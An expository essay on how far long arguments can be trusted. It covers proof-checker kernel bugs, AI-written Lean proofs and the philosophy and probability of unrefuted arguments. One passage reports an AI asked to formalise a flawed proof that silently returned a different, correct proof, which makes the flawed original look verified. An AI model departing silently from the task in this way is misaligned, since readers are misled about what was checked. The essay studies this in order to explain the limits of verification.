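The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you will reach 1 from any positive whole number. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid, and that Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. This bug made it possible to prove a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel with such a bug can be made to accept any claim.

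The usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people. The Collatz file had also passed a second kernel, nanoda, but only in an outdated version with an unrelated bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied the design of that part. So kernels can share mistakes, and adding another kernel may give less protection than it seems to. De Moura's team fixed the bug within an hour of the report.

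The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as proofs designed to mislead, and recommends the strictest checks for both. Breitner says he hasn't seen an AI system try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He still thought the real remedy was a kernel proved never to accept a false theorem, and he supervised Claude in writing one, called con-leche.

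According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, that proof depends on the consistency of the set theory it uses to model Lean's logic, and on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also make its verdicts wrong. To guard against this, con-leche has been translated into a different programming language as con-ron, which is very unlikely to be affected by the same bug.

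Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other proof checkers accepted the Riemann proof. They ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no working code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checks.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. A person who checked them all would need an error rate below one in two million to have an even chance of making no mistakes. In Sutherland's test, the program Nanoda checked them all in under 28 minutes. A program applies the same few rules each time, so it goes wrong only if the proof triggers a bug, and its errors don't accumulate with length as a tired reader's do.

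### When the formal proof is not the written one

When a written proof comes with a formal one, readers may assume that the computer has checked what they are reading. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a piece of school algebra why that doesn't follow. The theorem is that, whenever x is at least −1,

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

This is true, because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x is at least −1. But the written proof they used contains the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the claim that neither factor is ever negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the left side is 1.

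They gave this proof to ChatGPT-6 and asked it to write the same argument in Lean, in a form that compiles. The AI instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted. A reader who saw only the written proof and knew that its Lean version had passed would wrongly think the written proof was sound.

This happens because people usually have the AI revise its translation until Lean accepts it, without testing whether the translation still follows the original. If the original is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

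Bastounis and colleagues then looked at a much bigger case. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a fluid under an outside force to blow up, with its motion ceasing to be smooth after a finite time. OpenAI released a written paper and a Lean version. The two differ in places:

- One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker.
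- The paper bounds an effect of pressure using one measure of the flow. The Lean version uses two measures and reaches its bound by a different method.

The first difference comes from a sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. The paper's terms shrink with the cube of the distance from the centre, and the Lean version's with the fourth power. Such a sum is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's step looks fine, but Lean hasn't checked it. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Their comparison gives no reason to doubt the theorem, but it does give a reason to referee the paper like any other.

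Statements can also be mistranslated. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated large parts of 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for accuracy. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked at one book for which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements done, and concluded that none of those was accurate.

Some of these errors are subtle. Suppose a textbook refers to "the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers". There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translator can prove facts about a number that doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether a number described in this general way exists. This rules out a perfect translator, but doesn't establish how often good AI systems will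 mistranslate ordinary proofs.

### Truth without understanding

Gonthier's formal proof makes it certain that four colours are enough for any map, but Kempe's 1879 argument is still wrong. An AI system asked to put Kempe's proof into Lean might well return a correct proof by another method, and a student who kept reading Kempe would still come away with the false belief that both colour swaps are safe.

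The Riemann proof can't mislead anyone in this way because, as Torres points out, it has no written version that could differ from the code. On the same day, critics could at least read Masullo's 940-page draft and argue about it. Everyone knows from Alpöge's proof that the theorem is true, but at first nobody could explain why.

Mathematicians began working on that immediately. Within two days, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims that it doesn't prove. An illustrated website, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to the code. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the argument, and a shortened version was available by 25 November.

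People who only want to use the theorem can already do that, and thousands of published results assume it. Understanding matters to those who want to adapt the method to another problem or know where it would fail. Aaronson could dismiss some papers at a glance because he had worked out why a certain kind of algorithm couldn't exist, which he wouldn't have learned from a bare certificate. A certificate also doesn't show that a result is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks that Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 is 35.

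### Checking a proof in a few random places

A reader of Computational Complexity commented in September that Lean had made the PCP theorem obsolete. This theorem, which complexity theorists proved in 1992, is about probabilistically checkable proofs. It says that there is a mechanical way to rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to look at only a few places in it:

- The new version is longer, but its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the original length.
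- The checker tosses coins to decide where to look, and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is.
- If the original proof is correct, the checker always accepts the new version.
- If the claim has no proof of the original length, the checker rejects whatever the arguer has written at least half the time.

After twenty independent checks, a claim with no such proof has less than a one in a million chance of surviving.

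A proof with one bad step in a thousand looks fine almost everywhere, so the rewriting spreads the error out. In a toy version, we take every possible set of steps and write down whether it contains an odd or even number of flawed ones. If a proof has three steps and only step 2 is flawed, the odd sets are {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, which is four of the eight. The share is exactly half for any proof with at least one flaw, because adding or removing a given flawed step always switches a set between odd and even. One random entry therefore exposes the error half the time. The test that uses a random column of zeros and ones to check the multiplication of large tables works for the same reason.

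A dishonest arguer could write "even" everywhere. The hard part of the theorem is to let the checker also test whether the entries come from a proof while reading only a few of them. The table in the toy version would also be far too long, with 2^1000 entries for a thousand steps, so the real construction uses polynomials to keep it shorter.

The theorem would answer the problem of long conjunctive arguments, in which random checks almost never find the one flaw, but it needs a formal proof to start from. A computer can fill in the table only if it can calculate whether each step is valid. If the steps are sentences such as "this failure is somewhat unlikely", somebody has to judge every one of them first, which is the work the checker was supposed to avoid. Checking twenty random sentences of the original report instead would leave nearly all of it unchecked.

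Even in mathematics, the theorem lets us certify only that a proof exists. A failed check doesn't locate a flaw, and a successful one doesn't show that the arguer's published proof is sound, since the arguer could have encoded a different proof. The reader had a point about Lean, because there is little to gain from sampling the Riemann proof if a computer can check all of it in half an hour.

### Arguments about the world

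Outside pure mathematics, software is the most promising subject for machine-checked proofs. A program's behavior follows from its code by exact rules, so people can prove that the program meets a specification, as Breitner did for his kernel with Claude's help. They still have to ask whether the specification describes what they want and whether the machine running the program works correctly.

Most other arguments have only small parts that Lean could check. It could confirm that if Ana's train arrives at 11:15 and she walks for half an hour, she will be at the church by noon. Her friend would have to enter the arrival time, the length of the walk and the claim that the train is running as assumptions. A complete list of assumptions would help a critic, but the dispute would be about whether they are true, and Lean cannot prove from a printed timetable that the train is running.

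Adding a rule such as "if the timetable lists a train, it runs" would not help much, because the rule is false on the day of a strike. A formal proof stays valid whatever else we learn, since a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Ordinary evidence can stop supporting a conclusion when we learn something new. The timetable is a good reason to expect the train until somebody mentions the strike. Ana's friend could add "and there is no strike" to the rule, but would also have to exclude floods, fallen trees and broken signals, and would never be sure that the list was complete.

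Assigning probabilities to uncertain premises still leaves assumptions that Lean can't check. It can check that two independent events with a 90% chance each have an 81% chance of both happening, but not that the events were independent or that 90% was a sensible estimate.

Many claims also use words that nobody has defined exactly. To formalise an argument that England was rich in 1700 or that a dam is safe, someone would first have to replace "rich" and "safe" with precise conditions. People who agreed about the original claim might disagree about those conditions, and the formal proof would then not establish the claim as some of them meant it.

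## What to believe about a long argument that nobody has refuted

Most long arguments about the world depend on facts that a proof checker can't verify, such as whether a train is running. Readers still have to decide how much to believe these arguments, often knowing only that nobody has found a mistake. That should depend on how likely the argument was to contain a flaw before critics examined it, and how likely they were to find one if it was there.

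### Whether length is a reason for doubt

René Descartes thought that long deductions were risky mainly because people forget. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, he wrote that people can grasp a simple truth at a glance, such as that a triangle has three sides, but can't grasp a long deduction this way. They see that each step follows from the one before, and have to remember the earlier steps when they reach the last. Descartes described deduction as "borrowing its certainty from memory".

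His remedy was repetition. Someone who has worked out how A compares with B, B with C, C with D and D with E should run through the series repeatedly, faster each time, until hardly anything depends on memory. This might work for five quantities, but nobody can hold a hundred-page proof in mind at once. Repetition also doesn't help readers who make the same mistake every time.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume doubted people's reasoning as well as their memory. He wrote that the rules of mathematics are infallible but the people who apply them are not. We should therefore consider how often we have gone wrong before and how intricate the question is. Hume gives the example of merchants, who rely on their accountant's skill, which becomes less reliable as the accounts get longer, and also on setting the accounts out in a way that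 gives extra security.

Hume didn't think short sums were completely certain either. A long addition consists of many additions of two numbers, so if each of those were certain, the total would be too.

On this view, length matters because people have more chances to make a mistake, but a thousand additions by a very careful accountant may still be less likely to contain an error than ten by a careless one.

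Hume then took the doubt much further. He argued that if I may have made a mistake, I should lower my confidence in my conclusion. But my estimate of my own reliability may also be mistaken, so I should lower my confidence again, and so on until I have none left. He didn't think anyone could live this way, because people can no more stop judging than stop breathing.

The usual objection is that the later doubts needn't lower anyone's confidence. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, points out that our estimates may be too low as well as too high. Suppose an accountant is 90% sure of a total, then realises that the right level of confidence might be 85% or 95%. If these are equally likely, the accountant should still be 90% sure.

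Even if every doubt did lower our confidence, our confidence might not fall to zero. If the first doubt reduces it by 10%, the second by 1% of what remains, the third by 0.1% and so on, about 89% of it will be left. Hume's first doubt doesn't depend on the endless series, so these objections don't refute it.

### Doubting a deduction that contains no mistake

Philosophers still argue about whether a long deduction can give us knowledge. Combining many premises is risky even when each is probably true. In a lottery of a thousand tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but it doesn't follow that they all will. Deduction from a single premise looks safer, because a conclusion that really follows from a premise can't be less probable than the premise.

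Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, replies that a person can make a mistake in the deduction. In one example, someone expects to be 175.9 centimetres tall next week and deduces that their height will then be between 175 and 176 centimetres. There is a 10% chance that a hormone will make them grow by at least a centimetre, and a 10% chance that they will pick the wrong interval. If knowledge allows a risk of up to 10%, the premise and the deduction are each safe enough, but the chance that neither goes wrong is only 81%. So this person doesn't know the conclusion, even if they reason correctly and it turns out to be true.

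The same thing can happen in pure mathematics. Someone might start from a premise that has no chance of being false and deduce one thing after another, with a tiny risk of error at each step. After enough steps, the total risk is high. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that deduction gives us knowledge only if the combined risk from the premises and the deduction is small enough.

Suppose someone reasons through a long chain of simple steps and makes no mistakes, but knows that people sometimes do. This person has no reason to reject any particular step, but should think it likely that at least one is wrong. Schechter argues that it would therefore be irresponsible for them to believe the conclusion.

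Schechter considers an objection, based on the work of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that this doubt affects only what people should think about their own reasoning. They could be justified in believing the conclusion without being justified in believing that their belief is justified. Schechter answers with an example from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn, then learns that the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair people's reasoning without their noticing. The calculation is correct, but the pilot would be irresponsible to rely on it without checking.

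Not everyone accepts that these risks destroy knowledge. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that people can know even some objectively improbable truths. *Two notions of epistemic risk* accepts that risk can build up over a chain of deductions, but argues that this differs in kind from the risk of combining premises. These disagreements matter for a theory of knowledge, but the pilot's case is still convincing as a guide to action, whether or not the pilot "knows" which way to turn.

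Mathematicians can reasonably be more confident than the length of their proofs suggests. Schechter notes that other people usually check proofs extensively and compare the conclusions with examples and expert intuition. Also, when mathematicians think they have proved something, a proof of it or of something similar usually exists, as one did for Voevodsky's faulty lemma.

### Dwindling probabilities

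In history, even a perfectly careful reasoner usually has to combine claims that are only probable. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, himself a Christian, used this to criticise historical arguments for Christianity. He thinks Christian belief needs a different basis. *Why Necessary?*, CCEL's online copy of part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), includes a simple example about a party.

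Paul is 90% likely to be at the party. If he is there, Eleonore is 90% likely to be there, so her chance of being there is at least 81%. If she is there, Vonnie is 80% likely to be there, so Vonnie's chance is at least about 65%. If Vonnie is there, Jim is 95% likely to be there, so his chance is at least about 62%.

Plantinga thinks the historical argument loses probability in the same way. Its first steps are that God exists and that God would reveal something to people. Later steps concern what Jesus taught, whether he rose from the dead, and whether God endorsed his teaching by raising him. Plantinga gave most steps a probability of about 80% or 90%, which he considered generous, and multiplied the probabilities to get 35%.

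Plantinga's main target was an argument by the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who made several replies in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. One is that a conclusion can be true even if a step in the argument for it is false. Plantinga acknowledges this, which is why he says "at least". For example, Eleonore might go to the party without Paul. If there is a 50% chance that she goes if he doesn't, her overall chance of going is 86%, not 81%.

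Swinburne also points out that long arguments sometimes have very probable conclusions. Suppose you pick 90 widgets at random from a set of 100, and all 90 are red. It seems reasonable to be 90% sure that the other ten are red too. That means being almost 99% sure of each one, on average, given that the ones before it were red. Someone who capped each of those estimates at 90% would be at most 35% sure that all ten were red.

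Timothy McGrew (2004), in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?*, also rejected Plantinga's argument. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, attributes the mistake to confusing a probability before the evidence with one after it. On the same evidence, a specific claim can't be more probable than a general claim that it implies. But evidence for the specific claim can make both more probable than the general claim was before.

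For example, suppose a general claim is 50% likely to be true and a specific version of it is 10% likely. Somebody then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the specific version is true as if it is false. The specific version is now about 92% likely, so the general claim must be at least that likely.

Lydia McGrew compares this to getting an email from a stranger in Croatia who is interested in philosophy. Someone who had never heard of Croatia would have no reason to expect the email, but could still learn from it that somebody there had written to them.

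These replies show that Plantinga's multiplication doesn't limit how strong a historical argument can be, but they don't show that the evidence for any particular event is strong. People can only find that out by examining the evidence, not by counting steps.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which put his chance of passing all six below 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

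The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. His first criticism, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people forget to use conditional probabilities. The estimate for each stage should assume that the earlier stages went as required. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the fifth should look easier.

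People are reluctant to say that they are 98% or 99% sure of something, so splitting a claim into enough steps and multiplying their estimates can make almost anything look improbable. Some of the steps may also be unnecessary, because there are other ways to reach the same result.

Suppose a historian has found a letter and argues that a merchant called Pike once visited Lisbon:

1. The letter is genuine. This is 80% likely.
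2. Pike wrote it. This is 95% likely if the letter is genuine, and impossible if somebody forged it later.
3. Pike was in Lisbon when he wrote it. This is 95% likely if he wrote it.

A sceptic might estimate each claim separately. The second is 76% likely, because 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the third is about 72% likely, because 0.76 × 0.95 ≈ 0.72. The sceptic then multiplies all three:

0.80 × 0.76 × 0.72 ≈ 44%

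But this counts the risk of forgery three times, since the figures for the second and third claims already include it. With conditional probabilities, the calculation is

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 72%

Pike may have visited Lisbon even if the letter doesn't show it. If other records suggest a 30% chance that he did when the argument from the letter fails, that adds 0.28 × 0.30, or about 8 percentage points, for a total of about 81%. The sceptic started from the same facts about the letter and got little more than half that figure.

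Conditional probabilities aren't always higher, though. If one document puts Pike in Lisbon on 1 May and another puts him in London that day, each might be 70% likely to be right when judged by itself, but they can't both be right.

People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a probability. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways a plan could succeed and gives each a 10% chance, so the plan seems to have about a 65% chance of success. If the true chance of each is 2%, the plan's chance is about 18%. Multiplying probabilities is valid when the numbers are right, and one surprising election is weak evidence that people who multiply usually get answers that are too low. A critic who calls a long argument improbable should defend the estimate for each step, as the arguer does.

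### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation of this kind leaves out the chance that the whole argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, study this problem in reports about possible catastrophes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A).

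Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. That makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's estimate, with almost all of it coming from the possibility of a mistake in the report.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious flaws are never retracted. An argument can go wrong because of the theory it relies on, the way it applies that theory to the case, or a slip in the calculation. Ord and colleagues guess from error rates for drug doses in hospitals that even a simple calculation could have a one in a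 thousand chance of being wrong.

Allowing for a possible mistake doesn't always raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe. The same formula lowers an estimate that is close to certainty, and a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. The correction matters most when the estimated probability is extreme and the stakes are very high.

A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the overall risk falls to about two in a billion. But if both arguments use the same theory, an error in that theory may undermine both.

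The same reasoning applies to the 300-page report on the dam. The officials needed to be more than 99.9% sure that people could live safely below the dam. Suppose the report's estimate of the chance that the dam will fail is one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the report is flawed, and a 5% chance that the dam will fail if the report is flawed, the overall chance of failure is about 0.5%, five times the officials' limit of 0.1%. They could reduce this chance by asking engineers to look for flaws in the report.

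### What critics' silence is worth

Hume wrote that mathematicians grow more confident in a proof each time they go over it, more so when their friends approve, and most when all the experts do. But most arguments never get that much approval, and readers more often learn only that nobody has objected.

How much this should reassure them follows from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the chance that the argument has a flaw before we learn what the critics said, and let r be the chance that a critic finds and reports the flaw if there is one. Suppose k critics work independently, never object to a sound argument, and all stay silent. The chance that the argument is flawed is now

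p(1 − r)^k / [p(1 − r)^k + 1 − p]

Suppose five critics independently check each of a thousand arguments, half of which are flawed, and each critic has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a flawed argument. All five will miss the flaw in about 84 of the 500 flawed arguments, and they will have no objections to the 500 sound ones. About 14% of the 584 arguments that nobody has refuted will therefore be flawed.

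The result is very different if the critics hardly ever find flaws or all miss the same ones:

| What the five critics are like | Chance of a flaw, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| Each independently has a 30% chance of finding it | 14% |
| Half of all flaws are invisible to everyone, and each critic has a 60% chance of finding any other | 34% |
| There is a 30% chance that they all find it, and otherwise they all miss it | 41% |
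| Each independently has a 1% chance of finding it | 49% |

In the first three rows, each critic finds 30% of flaws on average. We therefore can't judge from one critic's detection rate alone how reassured to be when five critics report no flaws.

In the second row, adding more critics hardly helps. Even a thousand couldn't bring the chance of a flaw below a third, because they would all miss the invisible flaws. This happened in the stem cell study, where all 260 readers missed the same impossible heart failure grade. Adding one critic with a different kind of training may help more than adding many of the same kind.

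The last row roughly describes obfuscated arguments, such as the one about the factors of RSA-2048, where critics' failure to refute the argument is almost no evidence that it is correct.

Critics also have to look in the right places. Ord and colleagues mention a common search routine in the Java programming language that contained a bug for nine years. Many people used it without noticing the bug, because it appeared only with very long lists. Suppose that only 10% of an argument's readers study it closely, half of those would notice the flaw, and 60% of those who noticed would say so. Then r is 3%, and the silence of five readers lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 46%. Paying a few people to read the argument carefully would be more useful than showing it to many people who skim it.

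The formula also assumes that critics never object to sound arguments. If they object to 30% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones, neither their silence nor their objections help us tell which arguments are sound. Silence is informative when critics would probably object to a flawed argument but probably not to a sound one.

Experiments with planted errors can give a rough estimate of r, but an arguer who is trying to hide a flaw may make it much harder to find than the planted ones.

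### Long arguments and surprising conclusions

The lack of a refutation can be less reassuring for a long argument, because a longer argument is more likely to contain a flaw and each critic can check less of it. Suppose a short argument has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and each critic has an 80% chance of finding it. If five independent critics find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 in 28,000.

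Now suppose an argument ten times as long has a 60% chance of containing one flaw. Each critic has time to read only as much as before, and picks the parts at random. If the flaw exists, each critic has an 8% chance of finding it, so the silence of five critics lowers the chance of a flaw only from 60% to 50%. If the critics had ten times as long to read, or could tell which parts were likely to be wrong, their silence would again be strong evidence.

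Critics' silence is even less convincing when an argument's conclusion is surprising. A sound deductive argument must have a true conclusion, so the argument can't be more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true. A reader who has looked through an argument and still thinks its conclusion is only 1% likely must therefore think the argument is at least 99% likely to be flawed. If five critics, each with a 30% chance of detecting a flaw, then raised no objection, that figure would fall only to about 94%.

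An argument can also be suspect even when its conclusion is plausible, so Aaronson could reasonably doubt a supposed proof that P and NP are different before anyone found the mistake.

If engineers check the dam report and find no flaw, that could be enough to let people live below the dam. The officials started with a 10% chance that the report was flawed. If five independent engineers, each with a 30% chance of finding a flaw, find nothing, the chance that it is flawed falls to 1.8%. The chance that the dam will fail is then about 0.09%, just below the officials' limit of 0.1%. But if the engineers would all miss the same flaws, the chance of a flaw falls only to 7.2%. The chance of failure is then 0.36%, and the officials should not let people live below the dam yet.
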